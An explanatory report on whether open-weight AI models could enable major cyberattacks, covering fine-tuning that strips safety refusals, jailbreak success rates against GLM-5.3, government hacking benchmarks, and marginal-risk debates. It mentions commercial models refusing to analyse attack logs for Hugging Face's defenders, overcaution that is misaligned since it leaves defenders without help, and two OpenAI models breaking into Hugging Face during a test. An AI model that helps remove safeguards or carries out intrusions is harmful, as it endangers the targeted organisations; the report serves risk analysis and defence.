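# Could an open-weight AI model enable a major cyber or terrorist attack, and how would anyone know?

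## What is an open-weight model, and when does it enable an attack?

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, change and run on their own computers because its developer has published its weights, the numbers the model learned in training that determine its answers. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets people use the model only through a service it controls, such as a chatbot or a paid interface for programmers. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude are closed. Most of the capable open-weight models come from Chinese companies; *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8.

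Open-weight models are popular because people can run them privately. This lets a hospital use one without sending patient data to anybody, but it also lets a criminal or terrorist use one without the developer knowing. Open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones by some months, so an ability that first appears behind a company's controls may later become available without them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes the result, for models with dangerous abilities, as a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Whether that risk extends to a major cyber or terrorist attack depends on what the models can do and who uses them. Whether anyone could tell afterwards that a model had been used is a separate question of evidence.

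### Weights, fine-tuning and agent frameworks

A finished model is stored as a set of very large files of numbers. Producing those numbers is expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the files costs almost nothing by comparison, and anyone with a copy has the finished model without having paid to develop it.

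Open-weight models are usually not "open source", though people often call them that. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model. This hardly matters for misuse, because the weights are enough to run the model and alter it. Licence terms don't offer much protection either. The paper cites the allegation that Meta's models were used in Chinese military work, which their licence explicitly prohibited.

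The usual way to alter a model is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. A university might do this to improve a model's grasp of a language its developer neglected. The same process can add harmful skills or remove a model's trained habit of refusing dangerous requests. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. They add that even if a model resists thousands of steps of such training, running that many steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

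*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that one skilled team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the altered version, which attackers without that skill can then download. The framework carries some weight on this point because Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, wrote it with the safety organisation Concordia AI. It also notes that fine-tuning a model on ordinary, harmless data can accidentally erode its refusals. The fact that a model no longer refuses is therefore, on its own, poor evidence that its owner meant harm.

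A language model by itself mostly produces text. To act on a computer, it needs an agent framework, which is software that lets a model use tools and carry out many steps on its own. The framework gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model replies with a command, the framework runs it and returns the result, and the model chooses the next command. This loop continues until the model reaches the goal, gets stuck or runs out of budget. The loop matters for hacking because a break-in takes many steps, each of which depends on what the previous one revealed. The framework and the model are separate, and an attacker can often swap one model for another inside the same framework. A news story about "an AI agent" that broke into a company therefore does not by itself identify the model.

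### Four ways to use the same model

People can often use an open-weight model without downloading it, because its developer sells access to it, as the developer of a closed model does. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, calculated what its hacking tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro would have cost at the developers' advertised prices. It ran the same models that paying customers would have used, but not through either developer's service, so neither developer was involved in the tests.

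There are four routes, and they differ in who is in a position to notice something wrong.

| Route | Who runs the model | Who can see the use | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own service | The developer | The developer, which has the account details and can inspect requests | The developer |
| Another host | A company that runs the model and sells access to it | The host; ordinarily not the developer | The host |
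| Rented computers | The user, on a cloud company's machines | The cloud company knows the customer and the machines, but ordinarily not the requests | The cloud company, by closing the account |
| One's own hardware | The user | Nobody outside | Nobody, short of taking the machines |

A company that hosts an open-weight model may be able to see how customers use it but not check. It could vet its customers as carefully as the developer of a closed model does, or it could take payment without asking any questions. The evidence each route leaves for an investigator varies for the same reason.

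Complete privacy also limits which models an attacker can use. Some open-weight models run on a personal device, as Hedlin notes, while others need specialised hardware. Tse and colleagues think the danger from the largest models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because serving and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise. A lone attacker with an ordinary laptop, unlike an intelligence service, will therefore tend to be limited to a smaller and weaker model. Renting computers narrows the difference, but the rental company will then know whose card was used, even if it isn't the attacker's.

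These differences are easy to miss when an incident is known only by the name of the model. Suppose a criminal breaks into a company with the help of an open-weight DeepSeek model, using DeepSeek's own service. DeepSeek could inspect the requests and close the account, just as OpenAI or Anthropic could with a closed model. If nobody stopped the criminal, the monitoring failed, and the public release of the weights played no part. If the criminal instead ran the model on his own computer, no company could monitor how he used it. Only the second case is an example of the risk that people have in mind when they object to publishing weights.

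A ban from a developer's own service is less effective when the model's weights are public. Someone banned by DeepSeek can download the weights and keep using the same model, whereas a person banned from a closed service has to open a new account or find a different model.

Private use is not suspicious in itself, and most of it is surely innocent. In a 2024 report, NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, listed being able to use open models without sharing data with third parties as one of their benefits. But the same confidentiality protects someone planning an attack equally well.

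### Which safeguards survive publication

The developer of a closed model controls access to it, and most of the developer's safeguards depend on that control. It can check who its customers are, monitor for abuse, filter inputs and outputs, and close accounts. Once the weights are public, the developer can still do these things on its own service, but not where people run the model elsewhere. It can publish a filter alongside the model, but Casper and colleagues describe such external tools as trivial for users to disable.

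A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the power to withdraw the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and then went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month and which the company could not have recalled. A more drastic withdrawal came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its closed models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Such an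 order would not affect copies of an open-weight model already on other people's disks.

After releasing a model, a developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone install it, and an attacker has good reason to keep the old one. Download sites can remove a dangerous model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers such removal a significant barrier to casual misuse, though a motivated person can find a copy elsewhere.

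Closed models are not safe either. Tse and colleagues note that people have misused them through their ordinary user interfaces, and that the fine-tuning services some companies sell can override their safeguards. But developers keep partial control over how a closed model is used, while they have hardly any over an open-weight model running on a private machine.

Two safeguards remain in place when someone downloads a model's weights. One is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which is a weak safeguard because anyone with the weights can often undo it easily. When the UK AI Security Institute tested recent open-weight models on hacking tasks, refusals hardly interfered, even though nobody had tried to remove them.

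The other is to filter the training data. If the developer removes dangerous material before training, the model never learns it, so an attacker has no suppressed knowledge to recover. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) describes a joint study with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. In that study, filtering was more than ten times as effective at resisting harmful fine-tuning as defences added after training, without a significant loss of performance.

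That is the most encouraging number in this field, but Casper and colleagues describe the overall record as mixed. They report that filtering sharply reduced models' knowledge of biological risks in some studies, while one attempt to apply it to gpt-oss was ineffective. A filtered model can also still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example in a textbook. Filtering looks less promising against cyberattacks than against biological terrorism. It is unclear whether it can work at all for hacking, because much of what an attacker needs to know about a software flaw is also what a defender needs to know to fix it.

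Developers can still take more care before they publish. Tse and colleagues give the example of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai first gave to vetted security partners, then offered more widely as a service, and released as weights only after completing its safety evaluations. A staged release like this gives developers more time to find problems, but it doesn't restore any control once the weights are published.

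### Present, helpful or enabling

How serious an attack was and what part AI played in it are separate questions. A major incident is one that kills or badly injures many people, cuts a large population off from a service it depends on, such as electricity or hospital care, or causes billions of dollars in economic damage. Because this definition is based on harm rather than technique, it includes a crude attack that stops a region's ambulances for days and excludes a brilliant theft from a single company. A thousand small frauds committed with the same model might cost as much in total as a major incident, but they are a crime wave and require different evidence. Any such threshold is partly a matter of choice, and Tse and colleagues observe that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.

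People tend to confuse the claims that attackers had an AI model, that it helped them, and that it enabled the attack, though these differ greatly in strength. Suppose a gang paralyses a group of hospitals with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and the police find an open-weight model on a seized laptop. This shows only that the gang had a model, as plenty of people do. If saved sessions show that the gang used it to polish emails and repair faulty code, then the model helped. To say that it enabled the attack, someone has to show that the attack would have failed or been much smaller without it. That might be so if nobody in the gang could write working code, they had no one to buy it from, and their earlier attempts had failed.

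Actor attribution means establishing which person, group or state carried out an attack, while model attribution means establishing which AI model, if any, the attacker used. De Gregorio (2025) argues in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that open weights make model attribution harder because no provider logs the activity of a privately run model.

A model enables an attack, rather than just helping with it, when it supplies what Tse and colleagues call a "bottleneck capability", an ability whose presence or absence most directly decides whether a given harm can happen. Better emails are only a convenience to a gang that already gets into networks with ease, but a model supplies the bottleneck if it gets the gang in when that was the one thing the gang could not do. Speed can also be a bottleneck. If the victims will repair the flaw in three days and the gang needs five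 to attack, a model that halves the gang's time makes the attack possible. Scale can be a bottleneck too, as when a model lets a group with only enough people to attack ten companies attack a thousand.

"Without it" can mean without any AI or without this open-weight model in particular. If the gang could have got the same help from a closed chatbot, then AI enabled the attack but the published weights did not. This comparison is an example of assessing marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what attackers could do with the other tools available to them. Published weights could still enable an attack when a closed model is more capable, because the closed model's developer might notice the attack halfway through and close the account. The attackers could then get further with a weaker model that nobody can interrupt.

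## Why do some expect a major incident, and why do others doubt it?

People who expect a major incident make five claims. Closed models are becoming good enough at hacking to do serious damage. Open-weight models catch up with them within months. Nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public. Some people who download it will already want to cause harm and lack only the skill. Defenders cannot fix every weakness before those people exploit it. Doubters mostly accept that the models are improving and that release is irreversible. They dispute how much the weights add to what attackers could do without them, and many think defenders gain at least as much from the same models.

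### From Mythos to GLM-5.3

The claim about closed models is the least controversial. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first AI model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to do something the owner did not allow. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counted Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen since it began testing. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the level its safety policy labels "critical".

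Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the general public but gave trusted defenders access through Project Glasswing, to give them a head start before criminals had similar models. The defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Their head start lasted about five months. On 29 September, after Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3, Fasano and colleagues wrote for Anthropic that "those models have now arrived." Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for the research group Epoch AI, reports a slightly longer lag between the best closed models and GLM-5.3.

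Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used GLM-5.3 once the weights were released, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*.

It is harder to show that there are attackers who lack only skill, because people who have never managed an attack leave little trace. One hacker comes close. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a man who broke into at least 14 companies with the help of AI models, and whose working files were obtained by the security firm OALABS Research. He was careless enough to edit his CV, with his full name on it, on the hijacked server he was attacking from. His instructions to the models were often vague, and they did much of the technical work he seemed unable to do himself. The case shows AI making up for missing skill, though breaking into 14 companies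 falls far short of shutting down a region's hospitals. The man used closed models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but Uren thinks he could now do the same with Qwen 3.6 on his own machine.

The claim about slow defenders has experimental support. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. The model worked backwards from the fixes to the flaws and built attacks on six recent Firefox releases. A malicious web page could have stolen files and passwords from someone who only visited it, and the computing for the attack cost about $1,000. Security specialists call the time between a fix becoming visible and users having it installed the patch gap. Firefox updates itself, but plenty of industrial and hospital equipment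 does not, and some of it runs software that its maker no longer repairs.

### Who is warning, and of what

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They expected the most advanced models to transform both attack and defence, and wrote: "The timeline is not years, it is months." They added that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors" and shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use. They told organisations to install fixes faster, replace unsupported systems and assume that some break-ins will succeed.

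The agencies never mention open-weight models. Uren makes that connection, reading the warning as an admission that governments can no longer confine powerful hacking tools to well-meaning users because open-weight models have nearly caught up with closed ones. He calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors an "unwinnable battle" and wants governments to focus on securing computer systems instead. His reading is plausible, but the agencies would have had reason to issue the same advice even if every model were closed.

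Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in *The Defender's Window* in August that companies had released open-weight models with hacking abilities "only a few months behind the frontier". He added that the next one, due at the end of the month, seemed "likely to significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He did not name it, but The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* notes that his post linked to GLM-5.3. Anthropic and OpenAI also joined cloud, telecoms and financial companies in an open letter. The news report *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* quotes the letter's central sentence, "We have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses," and lists hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets.

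Both companies sell closed models and lose business to free ones. Lawfare reported in July 2026, citing a source whom Axios described as close to the Trump administration, that leading AI labs or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. Their commercial interest is a good reason to check their evidence, but it doesn't refute the argument, because some companies that publish weights share the worry. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), published after the company released two open-weight models, concedes that such models carry real misuse risks and that release is irreversible. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at hacking.

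Brockman and the Five Eyes agencies forecast more and faster attacks by less skilled people, which does not by itself imply a major incident. If a small fraction of attacks ends in catastrophe, more attacks should mean more catastrophes, but that fraction may fall as attacks increase, because many of the new attackers will be clumsy and most will be after money. Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, went further in April, saying that if Mythos reached criminals or hostile states, "it would be an actual disaster."

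### How much do published weights add?

The standard objection, which predates these models, is that analysts should judge an open-weight model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond closed models and older tools such as web search. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made this argument in February 2024 in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Withholding a model does not make anyone safer if the model only repeats information already in an encyclopaedia.

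Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for assessing how much risk open models add. The analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, establishes how much of that harm already occurs without open models, and checks how well existing defences cope. The analyst then examines the evidence of what open models add, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues compared seven earlier studies of misuse with these steps and found six incomplete, though they noted that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong.

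They also tried the method themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers had used such tools for years and defenders could use them too, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Their verdict on software flaws assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically. At the time, they knew of no attacker who had successfully used an open model this way. Anyone who cites the 2024 verdict today has to show that those assumptions still hold, and the Firefox experiment is a reason to doubt that they do.

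Kapoor and colleagues give no formula, but their reasoning is easy to put into numbers. For a given type of incident:

*marginal risk = expected incidents a year with the open-weight model − expected incidents a year without it*

*expected incidents a year = number of groups × attempts per group a year × chance that an attempt succeeds*

If many groups are trying to cause a major incident, a barely noticeable increase in each attempt's chance of success can make a large difference to the world. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 200 groups each make one attempt a year, and that an attempt has a 0.3% chance of success without AI and a 0.5% chance with an open-weight model. The expected number of incidents then rises from 0.6 to 1.0 a year, or two more every five years.

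The result depends heavily on what the attackers could have done otherwise, as a few changes to the example show.

| Invented scenario | Incidents a year without open weights | Incidents a year with them | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The groups have no other AI to turn to | 0.6 | 1.0 | +0.4 |
| A closed model gives the same help and its developer stops nobody | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| A closed model gives the same help, but its developer stops half the groups, which go back to their old methods | 0.8 | 1.0 | +0.2 |
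| The groups have no other AI, and open weights draw in 100 new groups | 0.6 | 1.5 | +0.9 |
| The groups have no other AI, and defenders use the open weights so well that the chance of success falls to 0.2% | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

Closed models may be just as easy to misuse, as the case of a hacker described by Uren suggests, and then publishing weights would add no risk. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, but none of the flags stopped him. Uren says this is because criminal hacking and legitimate security testing look the same to anyone who doesn't know the user's intent. Kapoor and colleagues raised the same problem two years earlier.

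The comparison may have changed since then. In Anthropic's simulated tests, attackers using simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic was testing its own product against a rival's, and the results are weak evidence of whether Claude's safeguards would stop an attacker who keeps trying new techniques. Still, if closed models have become harder to misuse since the 14 break-ins, open weights now add more to what attackers can do than they did then.

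Other doubters point to different ways an attacker could get a capable model. The programmer who blogs as antirez argues that "the real risk is leaks, not releases", because one malicious insider with access could publish a closed model's weights. Willison (2026) quotes the security specialist Thomas Ptacek, who believes that an open-weight model from 2025, combined with penetration-testing software, could already hack its way through most networks. If he is right, newer models add less risk than their test scores suggest, because people have already downloaded the older ones. His claim is not evidence that open-weight models are harmless, however.

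Thinking Machines Lab used a version of marginal risk to decide whether to publish its model Inkling. It ran internal tests, gave four outside organisations early access and fine-tuned the model to see how dangerous it could become. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of the open-weight models already available. The company calls such a finding "important but not sufficient". Comparing a model with those already available is a sensible test for one release, but it works badly for a series of them. If ten developers in turn each publish a model slightly better than the last, each can truthfully report that it added very little risk, even though the total risk grows with every release.

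### Would an open-weight Mythos have been "fine"?

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has put the doubters' case in a form that events could test. He objected to the alarm from the start, but in his April post *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* he conceded that the case of a Mythos-level open model was "admittedly more nuanced" than earlier scares, because the world's computer systems were already vulnerable.

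By early October GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month. Lambert judged it as capable as Mythos had been in April, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April, the world "would have been more or less fine". He thought incidents would have increased, but as an acceleration of the existing trend and not a "step change in risk". He argued that those raising the alarm had in effect made a falsifiable prediction that current open-weight models would cripple computer infrastructure and cause harm on a scale AI had not caused before, and he expected them to be wrong.

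A surge of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which people named "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert (2026) revisited his claim in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by it, but wrote "I'm nervous about it" and reminded readers that he was not a cyber expert. He now expected an expensive and turbulent change in how the whole industry handles software, and was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for it. He also gave more credit to people who had spoken soberly of a new era of instability. He still distinguished between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure going down, and he had seen only the former. He noted that even the Firefox exploit is one of several steps in an attack, since the attacker still has to set up a website and get people to visit it.

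Lambert deserves credit for stating a test, but a quiet September doesn't settle much, because major incidents are rare even on pessimistic assumptions. If incidents occur at random, the chance of seeing none in six weeks is 93% at 0.6 a year and 89% at 1.0 a year, the invented rates used earlier. Six quiet weeks therefore barely help distinguish the two rates. It would take nearly six years without a major incident for that outcome to be ten times as likely under the lower rate as under the higher one. Six quiet weeks are stronger evidence against the most alarming forecasts. If someone had predicted an average of one major incident a month, the chance of seeing none in that time would be only about 25%.

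GLM-5.3 in September is also an imperfect stand-in for Mythos in April, because by September defenders had spent months using Mythos and other models to find flaws. An accidental release in April would have given attackers the same ability before most of that work was done. The defenders' head start may partly explain the calm after GLM-5.3, and they would not have had it in the scenario Lambert imagines.

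Attackers also need time to learn a new tool. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Monday*, compare the public mood in late November to the first weeks of 2020, when confirmed Covid cases were few and people still expected to attend weddings. The signs of trouble they list are recent breaches and outages, including the loss of $6.34 billion in assets at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. A theft that large could arguably count as a major incident. But their list doesn't link any of these events to an open-weight model, and some of the outages came from botched upgrades.

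Scott Alexander gives a different argument for waiting. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argues that criminal hackers reveal themselves by attacking people, so society can see the harm, which he expects to reach billions of dollars, and then respond. A superintelligent AI planning a takeover, by contrast, would hide its intentions until it was ready to strike. Waiting works well for harms that build up gradually, but less well if the first clear sign is a major incident. No response can withdraw weights that are already public, though governments could still restrict the next model and defenders could still repair the systems that attackers had exploited.

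### Do defenders gain as much?

Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as useful to defenders. "An open world cannot have only open attack surfaces," the company wrote. "It must also have an open shield." According to Axios, Z.ai said GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Over 1,000 of the flaws, it said, were of critical or high severity. The company also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs.

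These figures, which come from Z.ai, show that a capable model is useful to defenders, but not that defenders need its weights. A company can use its own model to search for flaws, or scan other people's code as a service, without publishing the weights. Anthropic's partners found their 10,000 vulnerabilities with a closed model.

An incident at Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, is better evidence. In July two OpenAI models broke into its systems during an internal OpenAI test. The break-in left more than 17,000 log entries, too many for the security team to read quickly. According to ORF Middle East, the regional branch of the Observer Research Foundation think tank, Hugging Face first sent the logs to leading commercial models, including Anthropic's Fable 5. The models refused to analyse them because the logs were full of attack code, and the safety filters could not distinguish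 someone investigating an attack from someone preparing one. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which allowed it to analyse the logs without sending the stolen passwords in them to an outside company.

The weights made the difference in this case because they let Hugging Face work privately and without anyone's permission. OpenAI later invited the company into its programme for trusted defenders, but Siddharth Yadav argues in the ORF Middle East analysis that such programmes cannot solve the problem. Glasswing covers roughly 150 organisations, and nobody can know in advance who the next victim will be. A hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta would have to defend itself with whatever tools are publicly available. Yadav concludes that most countries should build their cyber defence on open models. The security researcher Joshua Saxe similarly warns, in *Banning Mythos represents a basic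 misunderstanding of AI cybersecurity*, that restrictions on closed models also hold back the start-ups and independent researchers who develop new defences. He still treats open models as a serious danger in another essay, *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*.

Hardly anyone disputes that defenders should have capable models. In an open letter published by OpenAI, the industry asked companies and governments to "put cyber-capable AI in the hands of defenders". People disagree about whether defenders should have to apply for access. An application process will always miss some of the people who need help. Publishing the weights would reach all of them, but it would also give the model to every attacker.

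But attackers and defenders with equal access to AI don't necessarily benefit equally. An attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a fix, test it and get it installed everywhere. A published fix can also show attackers where to look. AI can speed up all of the defender's work when one person controls the whole system. Brockman asked ChatGPT to check his personal website, and it found 13 problems in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour. A hospital can't let a model change its network that quickly, because the equipment has to keep working and suppliers who own some of it must approve any change.

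Defenders also have advantages, because they can see inside their own systems, watch for unusual behaviour and layer their protections so that one flaw is not enough for an attack to succeed. Brockman expects AI eventually to favour defenders, partly because models may learn to write far more secure code and to prove mathematically that it is safe. That could well be right for new software, but such advances would do less to protect organisations with old equipment and few technical staff, which include many of the hospitals and water plants where an attack could do the most harm.

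## How good are open-weight models at hacking?

In simulations, the best open-weight models can now break into a small company's poorly defended network without human help, and a successful attack costs tens of dollars. They perform about as well as the best closed models did four to seven months earlier. No test has yet shown an open-weight model getting into a well-defended network. Most of the evidence comes from two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the rest from security firms and AI companies.

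### Three kinds of test

A narrow task measures one skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. AISI's narrow tasks range from those a data analyst with little security knowledge could do to those that need more than ten years' experience. CAISI uses 285 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver must find a hidden piece of text. Because these tasks are short, testers can run many of them and get fairly precise scores. But the tasks don't show whether a model can combine its skills over many hours, or notice that a plan has failed and try something else.

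An exploit-writing benchmark tests whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. The best-known one, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, covers 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. As CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 together with the fix, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for 16 milestones, from making the program crash to "arbitrary code execution" (running any command the attacker likes). A model could therefore score 32% by making partial progress on most of the flaws without fully exploiting any of them.

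ExploitBench gives the model the flaw, so it doesn't test whether the model could have found it. The model also doesn't have to get the exploit to a victim. Reliability matters more in a real attack than on a benchmark because, as Anthropic points out, an attacker may get only one attempt.

A cyber range is a simulated computer network used to test attacks from start to finish. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Ranges are the closest of the three to a real attack, but each attempt is long, so testers usually run only about ten per model. Most ranges also leave out the people and tools that would try to stop an intruder.

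### GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and Kimi K3

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models. It gave each model five attempts at 70 narrow tasks. At every level of difficulty, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

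The open-weight models did worse on The Last Ones, where each model had ten attempts. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did not match Sonnet 4.5, which had not been among the best closed models at hacking. AISI combined the two kinds of test to estimate an overall lag of four to seven months. Its internal tests of models released between January and September 2025 had found a lag of six to ten months.

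AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. It also could not tell why models got stuck. A model may stop at step 11 because it lacks the knowledge for step 12, or because it has lost track of the task. The second problem might be easier to fix, for instance with a better agent framework.

The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with 28 cents for V4-Pro. These prices are for the developers' own services, so an attacker who wants privacy can't count on them. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 without the developer's service, on cloud servers with Nvidia's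 data-centre chips.

CAISI's assessment from the same month also found that GLM-5.2 was about as good as Opus 4.6, as AISI had found on its narrow tasks. CAISI combines several benchmarks into one score using a method inspired by item response theory, a statistical technique that accounts for how hard each task is. On its scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a model with an even chance at a task would go to odds of ten to one, or a 91% chance.

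The two bodies then tested Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, in the days before Moonshot published its weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the best US models. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. On ExploitBench it scored 32%, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). It did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the best US models did so on an average of 20.

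This weakness may come from distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The Decoder suggests that if Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, few of them would have concerned advanced hacking, because Anthropic blocks such requests. Kimi K3 could then have gained Claude's general abilities but not its hacking skills. If so, blocking dangerous requests would also slow competitors' progress in hacking. But GLM-5.3 appeared a month later and was much better at writing exploits, so any such obstacle did not last long.

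Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one attempt out of ten. Mythos Preview had become the first model of any kind to finish it only in April, with three successes in ten, followed by GPT-5.5 with two, as Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported. AISI and CAISI concluded from Kimi K3's one success that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, if someone told it to and gave it initial access.

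### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August under the title "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities", which suggests that the model learned to hack as a by-product of being trained to program. Z.ai published the weights two weeks later. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that this delay restricted access only temporarily, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Two weeks is enough time to find some problems in the model, but not to fix much of the world's software.

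Baptista and Chen reported in August that Z.ai's own results were mixed. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find security flaws in code and confirm that they are real, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. In a timed test, GLM-5.3 completed 105 exploit-writing tasks in two hours and 130 in six, while Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247. Mythos 5 also gained more from the extra four hours, which raised its total by 36%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.3.

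A high score on CyberGym doesn't mean that a model can find new flaws on demand. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that AI models produced 759 crashes in the CyberGym research, but manual checks found that only nine were previously unknown flaws. Someone has to do that checking, and an attacker with little skill may not be able to.

CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 in September and judged it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. In later tests by Anthropic, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*). A smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, according to the French news site Le Fil IA (2026). Costs depend heavily on the task. In Epoch AI's Firefox study, exploits cost roughly $1,000 each (Lee 2026, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*).

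Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but other results support its findings. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good at developing exploits as its predecessor. Z.ai itself reported an ExploitBench score of 54.4% for GLM-5.3. That is more than double the 21% to 24% that the government testers measured for GLM-5.2, and just below the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. Unlike Anthropic, Z.ai had an incentive not to make its model look too dangerous to publish.

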